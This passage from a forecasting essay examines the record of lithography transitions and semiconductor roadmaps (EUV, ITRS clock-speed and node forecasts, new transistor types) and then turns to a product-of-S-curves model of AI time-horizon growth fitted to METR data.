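| Experts' limit, about 1978 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Same light, larger lens | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
| Same light and lens, lower k1 | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
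| Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 0.30 | 43 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 12 |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 7 |

The k1 of 0.30 in the two EUV rows is an assumption, made so that the rows are easy to compare.

Between the 1978 limit and immersion, the smallest detail shrank by a factor of about 33. Larger apertures contributed a factor of 8.1 and lower k1 a factor of 3.3. A shorter wavelength, which experts had thought was the one practical way to improve optical lithography, contributed a factor of only 1.2.

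Manufacturers could go below 43 nanometres because the formula applies only to a single exposure. They can split a dense pattern between two masks and print the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first, a method called double patterning. The 2005 roadmap listed this as an option if it cost less than the alternatives. By 2014, according to EEJournal's *Whither Lithography?*, some companies had about seven years of experience with it and were moving on to four sets of lines. The limit is then mostly economic, since chip makers can keep adding exposures as long as the chips are worth the cost.

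### Ten transitions and how long they took

Replacements can also be slow to catch on. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied all ten new types of lithography machine that competed with a dominant older type between 1972 and 2009. Each new type could print finer details than the old one from its first sale, and customers knew about it and wanted finer details. Yet some took over in two years and others never did.

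Adner and Kapoor measured the years from the first commercial sale of a new type of lithography machine to the first year its market share exceeded the old type's. To explain why some transitions took longer than others, they distinguished a machine's performance on its own from its performance in use. A chip maker has to combine the machine with masks and resist, which usually come from other companies. Even an excellent machine is of little use if no resist responds properly to its light.

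They scored each transition on two factors. The first was the obstacles facing the new technique. To measure these, they counted articles in the trade journal *Solid State Technology* about mask and resist problems for each type of machine, leaving out articles published more than five years after its launch. They rated the obstacles as high if the count was above the average of 4.6 articles. The 32 industry experts they asked agreed with the ratings.

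The second factor was how much the old technique could still be improved. They compared the best machine of the old type on sale when the new type appeared with the best one sold later, and calculated how much of the improvement came from larger lenses and lower k1.

Combining the two factors gives four regimes:

| Obstacles facing the new technique | Room to extend the old one | Name of regime | Years to market dominance |
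|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Creative destruction | Contact to proximity, 2; proximity to projection, 2; projection to g-line, 5; 193 nm to 193 nm immersion, 4 |
| Low | High | Robust coexistence | G-line to i-line, 7 |
| High | Low | Resilience illusion | Projection to X-ray, never; projection to electron beam, never |
| High | High | Robust resilience | I-line to 248 nm, 11; 248 nm to 193 nm, 11; 193 nm to 157 nm, never |

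Contact printers pressed the mask against the wafer, proximity printers left a small gap, and projection machines used mirrors. Mercury lamps produce the g-line (436 nanometres) and i-line (365 nanometres) wavelengths. The other optical machines used lasers with the wavelengths shown.

Both factors affected the 248-nanometre machine. It went on sale in 1988, but existing resists didn't absorb enough light at that wavelength, so chemists had to develop a new kind. Conference papers about the problem began in 1984 and peaked in 1994, and sales of the machine took off as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, an improvement to masks had taken the resolution of i-line machines from 500 to 350 nanometres, so the 248-nanometre machine also faced stronger competition than it had at launch.

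Companies often improved old techniques because new ones threatened to replace them. When Nikon brought out the first i-line machine in 1985, Canon put its effort into larger lenses for g-line machines. Research on lens materials for 157-nanometre machines, which were meant to replace 193-nanometre ones, also produced better lenses for the 193-nanometre machines and helped keep them competitive.

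Sometimes the whole industry chose to extend the old technique. A 1991 roadmap forecast that 193-nanometre machines would launch in 1996, by which time 248-nanometre machines would have reached their limit of 250 nanometres. The new machines went on sale that year, but resist problems delayed their use. The 1997 roadmap therefore lowered its estimate of the old machines' limit to 150 nanometres, and the 1999 edition lowered it to 130, which they reached in 2001. The launch forecast was correct, but it was a poor guide to when manufacturers would depend on the new machines.

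Ten cases are few, and one of the four regimes contains a single transition. The durations are also approximate. Kapoor and Adner's 2007 trade-press article, *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, gave projection machines four years instead of two, and 248-nanometre machines 12 instead of 11. So the difference between five years and seven may not mean much, though the gap between seven and eleven is harder to dismiss.

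One of Adner and Kapoor's predictions also failed in its original form. They expected a long delay followed by a rapid takeover when the new technique faces serious obstacles and the old one has little room to improve. The g-line stepper took over from projection machines in five years, but X-ray and electron-beam machines never did. Adner and Kapoor treat this as partial support, since projection machines did prove vulnerable once a workable rival appeared. But a forecast that either X-ray or electron-beam machines would take over would have been wrong.

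### Could anyone have scored the transitions in advance?

Forecasters at the time would have found it very hard to score how far an old technique could still be extended. Adner and Kapoor's measure uses machines that companies sold after the new type appeared, so nobody could have calculated it at launch. They defend it partly by pointing out that the experts they interviewed agreed about which bottlenecks had limited each technique, but these interviews took place when most of the outcomes were known. Experts in 1978 had also agreed with each other, and they were wrong about how far the existing technique could be extended.

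The score also depends on what counts as a new technique. Adner and Kapoor treat immersion as a new type of machine, and therefore conclude that 193-nanometre lithography had little room left to improve in 2005. The ITRS chapter from the same year describes immersion as a way to extend optical lithography. On that view, the old technique still had plenty of room to improve, and the four-year transition was an upgrade to it.

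The obstacles facing a new technique are easier to judge beforehand. Engineers can test in a laboratory whether existing lenses, masks and resists work at a new wavelength. In 2005 they could also see that immersion would leave the wavelength unchanged, so most existing materials would still work.

Forecasters would have made some mistakes. The g-line stepper needed a new family of resists, and Kapoor and Adner wrote in 2007 that it had imposed "significant challenges" on suppliers, but in the later study they rated its obstacles as low. The article count also includes articles published up to five years after each launch, so it benefits from some hindsight.

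Still, a forecaster could have made a rough prediction using only the obstacles facing each new technique. The five techniques with low obstacles all took over within two to seven years. Of the five with high obstacles, two took 11 years and three never took over. The second factor helps to explain differences within the low-obstacle group.

Adner and Kapoor think their method predicts the pace of a transition better than looking at the new technique alone, though still not accurately. They are more confident about predicting when a transition will not happen. For example, they argue that hydrogen cars cannot threaten petrol cars for decades, because even if the fuel cells were ready in four years, the hydrogen supply network would not be.

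The 2007 article comes close to a real forecast. It warned that EUV would be subject to the same dynamics, and that the slowest part of a system that includes masks and resist would set the pace, but it gave no date. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale 12 years later.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography, planned and actual

EUV machines differ from earlier lithography machines in almost every part. High-powered lasers strike 50,000 drops of tin per second to produce the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) follows the technique back to American experiments in 1981.

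The main expectations and outcomes were:

- 1986: Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented early results, and his audience found it hard to believe that he had made an image by bending X-rays. In the same year, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a similar project to the American government. Reviewers rejected the idea that silicon chips would ever need details of 0.1 microns. Chip makers were close to that size by 2001.
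- Early 1990s: EUV appeared on roadmaps for the next generation of lithography, as Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014) recalls. Intel committed $200 million in 1992. About 20 years later, EUV was still not ready for production.
- 2005: The ITRS expected optical lithography to last through the 45-nanometre generation. It thought that 32 nanometres, which the 2001 edition had scheduled for 2013, would probably require EUV or one of two alternatives: printing without a mask, or pressing the pattern into the resist with a template. Manufacturers used optical lithography at 32 nanometres after all.
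- 2009: The roadmap's lithography group set deadlines for choosing a technique, the end of 2012 for 22 nanometres and the end of 2015 for 16. Neisser and Wurm (2012), in *ITRS lithography roadmap*, remarked that one might have expected the list of options to be much shorter by 2012.
- 2013: The Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, shipped the first ones that it called production-ready.
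- 2019: The first electronic devices with EUV-made chips went on sale.

Six years passed between the supplier calling the machine "production-ready" and the first products made with it, even though the machine already existed and customers had been waiting for it since the 1990s. A forecaster would have done better to look for evidence that chip makers could use the machine profitably than to rely on the supplier's announcement.

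VerWey writes that the industry understood the limits of the previous technique, deep ultraviolet lithography, as early as the 1980s. This is broadly true, since engineers knew they would eventually want a much shorter wavelength, but it did not help them predict when the change would come. The 1986 reviewers did not expect chip makers to need such fine details at all, while the later roadmaps put the need for EUV too early.

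### The rivals that lost

X-ray lithography had the most support in the early 1980s. It had no lens to shrink the image, so its masks had to carry the pattern at its final size, and the mask materials that worked with X-rays were not rigid enough for reliable manufacturing. IBM and NTT eventually abandoned it after concluding that they could not solve the mask problems.

EUV descends from another kind of X-ray lithography, which used mirrors to shrink the image. Its developers originally called it "soft X-ray projection lithography". They renamed it EUV in 1993, partly to avoid association with the failing X-ray technique and partly to make it sound like an extension of deep ultraviolet lithography, which worked. So the experts who expected X-rays to replace optical light were arguably right about the physics, but they had a different machine in mind and were about 40 years early.

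Electron beams were supposed to replace optical lithography. They can draw extremely fine patterns directly on the resist, without a mask, but they draw one part at a time, and a single wafer could take as long as ten hours. Chip makers mostly kept them for specialised products made in small numbers. Mask makers, however, adopted them to make more accurate masks, which helped optical lithography.

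The industry chose water immersion over the third rival, 157-nanometre lithography, which had seemed like the natural next step after 193 nanometres. The 157-nanometre approach needed a new laser, new mask materials and lenses made with far more calcium fluoride, which was difficult to manufacture. Immersion could reuse the existing lasers, masks and resists with fairly small improvements. It also raised the aperture from just under 1 to 1.35, which, according to the Rayleigh formula, makes the smallest detail at least 26 percent smaller if nothing else changes. Moving from 193 to 157 nanometres makes it 19 percent smaller.

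A forecaster could have made this comparison once immersion was a serious option, because it requires only the formula and a list of what each technique would need. Before then, a forecaster who looked only at the wavelengths would have picked 157-nanometre lithography.

### High-aperture machines in 2026

ASML's latest machines use the same 13.5-nanometre wavelength but raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest printable detail 40 percent smaller for the same k1. Intel and ASML finished installing the first commercial one in Oregon in 2024. In May 2026 ASML's chief executive said he expected the first chips made with these machines within a few months (Techzine, *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months*).

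He was right. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using the machines to make some of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors. Intel uses the new machines only for certain layers, and it can also print those layers on the older EUV machines with the same share of working chips. By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on the new machines, which ASML (2026) says includes wafers for testing and research as well as production.

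Other manufacturers have been more cautious about High NA EUV. In July, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC were still evaluating it, according to Lapedus in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. The machines cost up to $400 million each, and TSMC had called them too expensive. Huang (2026) counted 10 in operation at four customers and three more on the way, and argued in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption now depends mainly on whether chip makers can justify the cost.

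ASML (2026) announced in September that Samsung intends to use the machines to mass-produce memory chips by 2028. TSMC plans to use them in volume production from 2030.

The new machines also print a smaller area at a time, so manufacturers may have to make a large chip in two exposures and join the halves. A mask twice as long would remove this restriction. ASML (2026), in a joint announcement with TSMC, set targets of 2031 for a pilot line making 12-inch masks and 2033 for machines that use them in production. Everyone who makes, inspects or handles masks would have to change equipment, but the current 6-inch masks work in the meantime.

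In Adner and Kapoor's scheme, the closest match is probably the move from the g-line to the i-line. The new technology faces fairly low obstacles because it uses the same wavelength and, for now, the same mask size. The old machines also have room to improve, since manufacturers can use them for multiple exposures. The move to the i-line took seven years, which suggests 2031 for this transition, counting from 2024. This is a very rough estimate because it rests on a single precedent, and the new machine, at $400 million, costs much more than an i-line machine did. The estimate is, however, consistent with TSMC's plan to start in 2030.

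### Which of the three dates is easiest to forecast

The lithography record is most useful for forecasting when a replacement will matter in practice, and only once the replacement exists. Engineers can then find out what else has to change before customers can use it. If little else has to change, the transition may take a few years. If the new technique needs new masks, resists and lenses, a forecaster can fairly confidently rule out a quick takeover, but cannot tell whether adoption will take 11 years or never happen.

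Forecasters have a much worse record of predicting when an old technique will stop improving. The forecasts of 1978, 1994 and 2005 all predicted the end of optical lithography too early. These three errors offer no reliable way to decide how many years to add to a new forecast. It would be more useful to check whether each number in the calculation describes the physics or current practice.

Lithography is a weak test of whether forecasters can predict inventions. Companies were investing in X-rays and electron beams before 1970, and researchers had demonstrated the basic idea of EUV by the mid-1980s. Forecasters therefore spent most of this period choosing among techniques that had already been invented, and they still often chose the wrong one.

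## Which roadmap dates held and which failed

Lithography forecasters mostly erred in one direction, expecting the old technique to reach its limits sooner than it did. The rest of the roadmap has errors in both directions. In the 1990s manufacturers shrank chip features faster than planned, but processors never came near the speeds projected in later editions.

### Shrinking ahead of schedule

The 1994 roadmap kept the industry's usual pace. In the 1980s, memory makers introduced new manufacturing technology every three years and logic chip makers then adopted it, according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013). In the 1990s, logic chip makers moved to a two-year pace, and memory makers soon followed.

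| Node (nm) | Year in the 1994 roadmap | Year of production | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1995 | 1995 | 0 |
| 250 | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 180 | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 130 | 2004 | 2001 | 3 |

The error grew by a year with each node because the roadmappers misjudged the rate. In 1997 the industry was only one year ahead, which anyone could have attributed to luck.

The 2001 roadmap forecast a return to the three-year cycle, with 65 nanometres in 2007 and 45 in 2010. This was almost exactly right for DRAM half-pitch, the ITRS's own measure, but too slow when judged by the names of commercial processes. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) gives a DRAM half-pitch of 65 nanometres for that year, as forecast, and 68 for processor wiring, where the 2001 edition had 65. But Intel began selling processors made with what it called a 45-nanometre process in November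 2007, three years ahead of the roadmap.

### How node names came loose from measurements

Two measurements of Intel's 45-nanometre process differed from the figure in its name. The half-pitch of the lowest wiring was about 80 nanometres, and the gate, which switches the transistor's current on and off, was about 35 nanometres long.

Node names had begun to diverge from physical dimensions years earlier. Processor makers were shortening gates faster than they were narrowing the spaces between wires, so the 2001 ITRS listed a gate length of 65 nanometres for processors at the 130-nanometre node. Some companies also introduced "half nodes", such as 150 nanometres. Even the official labels were approximate, since a strict shrink from 350 nanometres in 1995 gives 123.7 nanometres for the node called 130.

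At that time the size in the name was larger than the smallest feature, but later it was smaller than any feature on the chip. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) notes that IBM announced the first 2-nanometre chip technology in May 2021. The gates on that chip were about 12 nanometres long and 44 nanometres apart.

A company can therefore meet a node date partly by choosing what to call its process. A forecast about nodes is worth scoring only if it specifies a measurement, such as half-pitch or transistors per square millimetre.

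### Dennard scaling and leakage

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps. Dennard scaling, which let smaller transistors run faster without making chips hotter, is named after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues at IBM in 1974. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

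Capacitance is the charge the transistor needs per volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same proportion. Capacitance falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and the transistor can switch 1.43 times as often. Its power therefore falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 ≈ 0.49 of what it was. Its area also falls to 0.49, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

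Dennard scaling depends on lowering the supply voltage. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers also have to lower its threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. But some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. Dennard and his colleagues pointed out in the same 1974 paper that this relationship between threshold and leakage stays the same as transistors shrink.

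Current also leaks through the insulating layer under the gate. By 2001 engineers had thinned this layer to less than two nanometres, thin enough for electrons to pass through by a quantum effect called tunnelling.

If engineers stop lowering the voltage but keep scaling everything else as before, each transistor uses about the same power (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 ≈ 1) in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every node.

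In 2001 the roadmap projected that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.1 volts to 0.7 by 2007. The 2007 edition lists 1.1 volts for that year, so the voltage had not fallen at all. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so this difference alone makes it about 2.5 times as high as it would have been at 0.7 volts.

### Clock speeds on the roadmap and in real processors

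The table compares three editions of the roadmap with real processors. All figures are in GHz.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | Real processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | – | – | 2.0 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | – |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 3–4 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | – |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 | 12.4 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 14.3 | 5.8 |

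The real speeds for 2001 and 2005 come from *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, a lecture by an Intel engineer (Young, 2005). The range for 2010 comes from *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), which contrasts it with an early roadmap estimate of 10 GHz for processors at the 45-nanometre node. The 2022 figure is the top speed of Intel's Core i9-13900K, a speed that one or two of its cores can reach for short periods.

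Real processors were slightly ahead of the roadmap in 2001 but well behind it by 2005, and Intel had already cancelled a planned 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4. The roadmappers nevertheless raised their long-term figures. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reported that in July 2005 Bob Doering, who represented the American industry on the roadmap committee, called the proposed new edition "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures of scaling.

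The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) bases its clock-speed figures on an expected 17 percent yearly gain in transistor speed and an assumption that, by 2007, designers would divide a processor's work into steps just long enough for a signal to pass through 12 of the simplest logic gates.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the same edition's limits on power. Between 2007 and 2020, the number of transistors on a fast processor was to rise 16-fold and the clock frequency 7.9-fold, while the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.7 volts. If each transistor's capacitance shrinks in line with the wiring, to about 0.21 of its former value, the change in switching power is roughly:

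16 × 0.21 × 0.40 × 7.9 ≈ 10.6

But the tables allowed the chip's total power to rise only from 189 to 198 watts. The mismatch would be somewhat less than tenfold, because many of the extra transistors would be memory that rarely switches, but it is still large enough that a reader with the tables and the power formula could have doubted the clock figures in 2005.

The 2007 edition cut expected growth from 17 percent a year to about 8. It attributes the cut to the recent slowdown in real processors and to a limit of about 200 watts per chip, which is higher than the 130 watts that Kahng reports. The 2011 edition lowered expected growth again, to about 4 percent a year.

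Small differences in a growth rate matter a great deal over 15 years. Starting from 4.7 GHz in 2007, the frequency in 2022 is 4.7 × (1 + g)^15, where g is the yearly growth rate:

| Growth rate | Edition | Frequency in 2022 (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2% | 2005 | 51 |
| 8% | 2007 | 15 |
| 4% | 2011 | 8.5 |
| 1.4% | Rate needed to reach the real figure | 5.8 |

This comparison makes the 2005 edition look more accurate than it was, because that edition forecast 9.3 GHz for 2007, twice the starting point used here. The 2007 edition cut the forecast for 2020 from 73.1 GHz to 12.4 GHz, a factor of 5.9. Lowering the starting point to match the speed of existing processors accounts for a factor of 2.0, and forecasting slower growth accounts for a factor of 3.0.

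Each revision was in the right direction but too small. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) says that clock frequencies levelled off around 2006 because of leakage and heat. If so, the roadmappers first cut their forecast about a year after the trend had ended, and were still forecasting steady growth five years after it ended.

### New kinds of transistor

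The roadmappers were better at predicting how engineers would control leakage. Gargini and others who now run the IRDS, the ITRS's successor, say the roadmap identified the main changes to the transistor since 2000 well in advance. The record largely supports them on which changes were coming, but much less on the timing.

The 2001 edition described the problem with the gate insulator precisely. Engineers could not make the layer much thinner, so they would have to replace it with a "high-k" material, which lets the gate control the current just as well through a thicker layer. The edition also said that the gate itself, then made of a form of silicon, would have to change. It forecast that chipmakers would need high-k insulators by around 2005.

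Intel shipped the first processors with high-k insulators and metal gates in November 2007. The roadmap had the right materials, but its date was about two years too early. The roadmappers also wrongly expected low-power chips, such as those in phones, to switch first, because leakage drains batteries. Intel used the new gates in fast processors for PCs and servers, and most phone chips followed several years later.

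The same edition said that manufacturers might adopt transistors with more than one gate surface, including FinFETs, by about 2007. University researchers had already built FinFETs by then, so meeting the forecast required no new invention. Intel sold the first processors with them in 2012. The final ITRS, from 2015, listed the next step, gate-all-around transistors such as Intel's RibbonFETs, as an option from 2019. Samsung began producing them in 2022, and Intel and TSMC followed in 2025.

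Something similar happened with memory. In 2001 the roadmappers expected manufacturers to lay out DRAM cells more compactly from 2003, cutting the layout factor from 8 to 6. When manufacturers had not done so by 2005, the roadmappers moved the date to 2008. According to the 2007 ITRS, manufacturers made the change in 2006, three years after the first forecast date and two years before the revised one.

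| Change | Edition | Forecast year | Actual year | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k insulator | 2001 | 2005 | 2007 | 4 | 6 |
| FinFET or similar | 2001 | 2007 | 2012 | 6 | 11 |
| Gate-all-around | 2015 | 2019 | 2022 | 4 | 7 |
| DRAM layout factor of 6 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2 | 5 |
| DRAM layout factor of 6 | 2005 | 2008 | 2006 | 3 | 1 |

In four of the five cases, the industry waited 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as forecast. The exception is the second DRAM forecast, made only a year before the change and just after a disappointment. Five forecasts are too few to establish a rule, and two of them concern the same change.

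The roadmap also listed options that came to nothing, which somewhat weakens the claim of foresight. A list with several candidates for each problem has a good chance of including the one that succeeds. The 2007 edition, for example, had expanded sections on three possible ways around the limits of copper wiring: stacking chips and wafers, sending signals as light, and using carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack chips routinely, but neither light nor nanotubes has replaced the copper wires inside ordinary processors.

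### The wafers that never grew

Chip makers had also regularly moved to larger wafers. A larger wafer holds more chips, and many manufacturing steps take about the same time whatever the wafer's size. The move from 200 to 300 millimetres began around 2001, and chip makers aimed to cut the cost per chip by more than 30 percent. The next size, 450 millimetres, had 2.25 times the area.

The 2001 edition of the roadmap scheduled the first production on 450-millimetre wafers for 2013. The 2005 edition moved it up to 2012, and the 2007 edition kept that date but changed the entry in the table to "300 or 450". Intel, Samsung, TSMC and others formed a consortium in 2011 to develop the larger wafers, but ASML paused work on machines for them in 2013, the consortium closed a few years later, and production never began. The most advanced factories still use 300-millimetre wafers.

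In 2001 the roadmappers doubted whether the usual way of growing silicon crystals would work economically at that size, and in both later editions they called the timing of the change uncertain. But the date mostly reflected what the industry needed. Chip makers wanted the cost per transistor to fall by 29 percent a year, and larger wafers were one of the few ways to help achieve that.

That reasoning did not settle who would pay. Equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every machine in the factory, and their customers would then have needed fewer machines. The gain was also shrinking, because a lithography machine exposes a wafer one small area at a time and so takes longer on a larger one, and lithography made up a growing share of the cost. No single company could solve this the way Intel solved the high-k problem, since larger wafers are useless unless nearly every supplier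 makes the change.

### The forecast that shrinking would stop in 2021

The last ITRS, the 2015 edition, projected that gates would shorten to about 10 nanometres by 2021 and then stay at that length. The 2013 edition had projected that they would keep getting shorter until at least 2028.

The 2015 edition of the roadmap predicted gate lengths much better than earlier editions had. It correctly predicted that gates would stop getting much shorter, though they levelled off before reaching 10 nanometres. The 2001 edition had predicted 9-nanometre gates by 2016, when real gates were about 20 nanometres long. The 2007 edition had predicted 4.5 nanometres by 2022, when gates in the most advanced chips were roughly three to four times as long.

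The forecast was wrong if it meant, as many readers thought, that transistors would stop shrinking. Manufacturers kept increasing the number of transistors per square millimetre after 2021, though more slowly than before, by placing gates and wires closer together and rearranging the layout. The economic version of the claim, that further shrinking would no longer pay, is harder to judge. Bajarin's finding that the cost per transistor is rising at the newest generations supports it, but companies are still paying for those generations.

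This forecast was roughly right about gates and wrong about density, and the evidence on cost is mixed. Anyone who scores it as a single prediction about "the end of shrinking" can call it right or wrong, depending on which of these measures they choose.

### What a fair test would be

Defenders of the roadmap can reply that the missed figures were targets, set partly to encourage research. This is a reasonable defence of the 28.8 GHz figure for 2016. It is much weaker for the 2005 edition, which gave 5.2 GHz for 2005 when real processors ran at 3.8 GHz, because there is little reason to set an ambitious target for the current year. Ambition also cannot explain why the 1994 roadmap's dates were too late.

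A fair test would use only the figures that the roadmappers had reason to believe, which the colour coding helps to identify. In 2001 the roadmap marked a DRAM layout factor of 6 yellow (solution known) from 2003, so its three-year delay counts as a miss. It marked a factor of 4 red (no known solution) for 2013. That red label was a good warning, because by 2005 the roadmappers had removed every factor below 6 from their tables, which run to 2020.

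The test would also need a fixed edition and a simple rival forecast. The obvious one is that the recent trend continues. Young's figures show clock frequency rising from 0.4 GHz in 1997 to 2.0 GHz in 2001. Another four years at that rate would have meant 10 GHz in 2005. The 2001 edition's forecast was 5.2 GHz and the real figure was 3.8 GHz, so the roadmappers came closer than the trend. They knew that designers were running out of ways to divide the work into shorter steps. They also came closer on DRAM half-pitch, where a continued two-year cycle would have given about 46 nanometres in 2007 instead of 65.

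The 1994 roadmap continued the existing trend, so it had no advantage over extrapolating that trend when the pace changed. In 2005, a forecaster who assumed that clock speeds would stay at 3.8 GHz would have been far closer than the ITRS for every later year in its tables.

Finally, the scorer has to decide beforehand whether a workaround counts as success. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* quotes a lesson from the ITRS chairman: "Predictors of Engineering Limits have Always been Proven Wrong by The Right Improvements." One of its examples is the switch from one processing core to several. But that switch did not overcome the limit on clock frequency. Engineers accepted the limit and found another way to make computers faster, which only helps with work that a program can divide among cores. If every workaround counts, no prediction of a limit can ever come true. (The chairman's second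 lesson was that real fundamental limits do exist.)

### Problems, solutions and dates

The roadmappers were most reliable at identifying problems. Engineers knew about leakage decades before it became critical, and the 2001 edition described the failing gate insulator six years before Intel replaced it. The roadmappers' worst mistake was about heat. They knew in 2001 that it would discourage designers from dividing work into ever shorter steps, but they did not treat a chip's total power as a limit on its clock frequency until 2007.

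The roadmappers were also fairly good at naming solutions, at least for the transistor. The 2001 edition included high-k insulators, metal gates and FinFETs, and the industry adopted all three. Researchers had already made each of these in a laboratory. For clock frequency, the roadmappers had no comparable device, only a growth rate they wanted to maintain and a general expectation that better design would make it possible.

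Dates were the weakest part of the roadmaps. Forecasts for new transistor structures made four to six years ahead were off by two to five years. Dates for ordinary shrinking were better, but still drifted by a year per node in the 1990s. The dates that failed completely, for 450-millimetre wafers and for clocks above 10 GHz, were derived from what the industry needed to stay on trend. Such a need gives engineers a reason to look for a solution, but it is poor evidence that they will find one by a particular year.

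## Does continued AI progress require new paradigms?

Chip makers kept transistor counts growing by replacing each technique as it neared its limit. If AI progress works the same way, it will last only as long as developers keep finding new training paradigms. Ge and colleagues made the clearest formal case for this view in February 2026. They argued that AI's seemingly exponential growth came from two technologies, that the first had already begun to slow, and that the second would begin to slow by the middle of the year. Models released since then have done much better than Ge and colleagues forecast, though the forecast could have failed for reasons that don't undermine the underlying argument.

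### Capability as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues describe a model's time horizon as:

time horizon = c × base × (1 + r × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are both S-curves that depend only on the model's release date. The constants c and r, estimated from the data, set how much each curve contributes. If a model has no reasoning training, the reasoning term is zero and the time horizon is c × base.

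The components multiply, so improving the base model also increases the gain from reasoning. Suppose a base model has a time horizon of 20 minutes and reasoning makes it six times as long, or 2 hours. If developers then double the base model's time horizon to 40 minutes, the horizon with reasoning doubles to 4 hours. If the components were additive, reasoning would contribute a fixed 100 minutes, and the same improvement would bring the total to only 2 hours 20 minutes.

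Ge and colleagues defend multiplication by arguing that reasoning requires a strong base model and makes such a model much more useful. That seems reasonable, but they also say that validating the assumption would take substantial work.

### The theorem

To see what a product of S-curves does over time, Ge and colleagues drop the constants and consider k components, all equally steep, with inflection points spaced α apart:

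f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1 with its inflection point at u = 0. They prove that if α is at least 2, f passes through three phases:

- Until x = 0, f grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx), to within a factor of five.
- From x = 0 to the last inflection point, f is very roughly exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²).
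- After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

So once the last component passes its inflection point, capability can at most quadruple, which is two more doublings.

The middle phase is easier to understand through the growth rate of f, meaning its proportional increase per unit of time. This is the slope of the logarithm of f. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the slope of ln σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), so:

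growth rate = the sum of 1 − σ(x − iα), for i from 1 to k

A component far below its ceiling contributes about 1 to this sum, and a saturated one contributes about 0. The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of components that have not yet saturated. With four components spaced two units apart, the inflection points are at 2, 4, 6 and 8:

| Time x | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | Growth rate | Doubling time |
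|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.86 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 4.95 |

Exponential growth requires a constant growth rate, but here the rate falls from about 3.9 to 2.0 to 0.1, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Ge and colleagues are therefore speaking loosely when they write that progress "continues exponentially until the final inflection point". To hold the growth rate at 2, developers would have to add a new component every time an old one saturated. This is the formal version of Kurzweil's cascade, except that Kurzweil was confident the next paradigm would arrive.

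In the simplified model, the fourth component contributes as much growth as any other at x = 0, even though it has reached only 0.03 percent of its ceiling. In effect, a paradigm that nobody has invented is already speeding up progress. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to real models avoids this. Because of the "1 +" in its formula, reasoning has almost no effect while it is weak, then adds a burst of growth, then stops adding to growth.

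The difference matters because progress from a fixed set of components, as in the theorem, can only slow down, while AI progress has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the doubling time of the time horizon was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the product model is right, new components must have been added.

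How soon the next component is needed depends on how much improvement the existing ones can provide. A component that can eventually multiply the time horizon by 100 provides 6.6 doublings, which would last almost four years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at four months. Nobody knows the actual multiplier for reasoning.

### What the fits found

Ge and colleagues fitted their model to METR's results for 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They tried S-curves, exponentials, and splines (flexible curves made by joining polynomials) for the two components. They also fitted one S-curve directly to the time horizons.

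| Curve | Mean squared error | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | June 2025 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | 204 | Base, November 2024; reasoning, June 2026 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | None |
| Two splines multiplied | 512 | Not given |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 | None |

At face value, the comparison favors the S-curves. The dates also fit a neat story in which base models passed their inflection point two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and reasoning became the main source of progress until it was due to pass its own inflection point.

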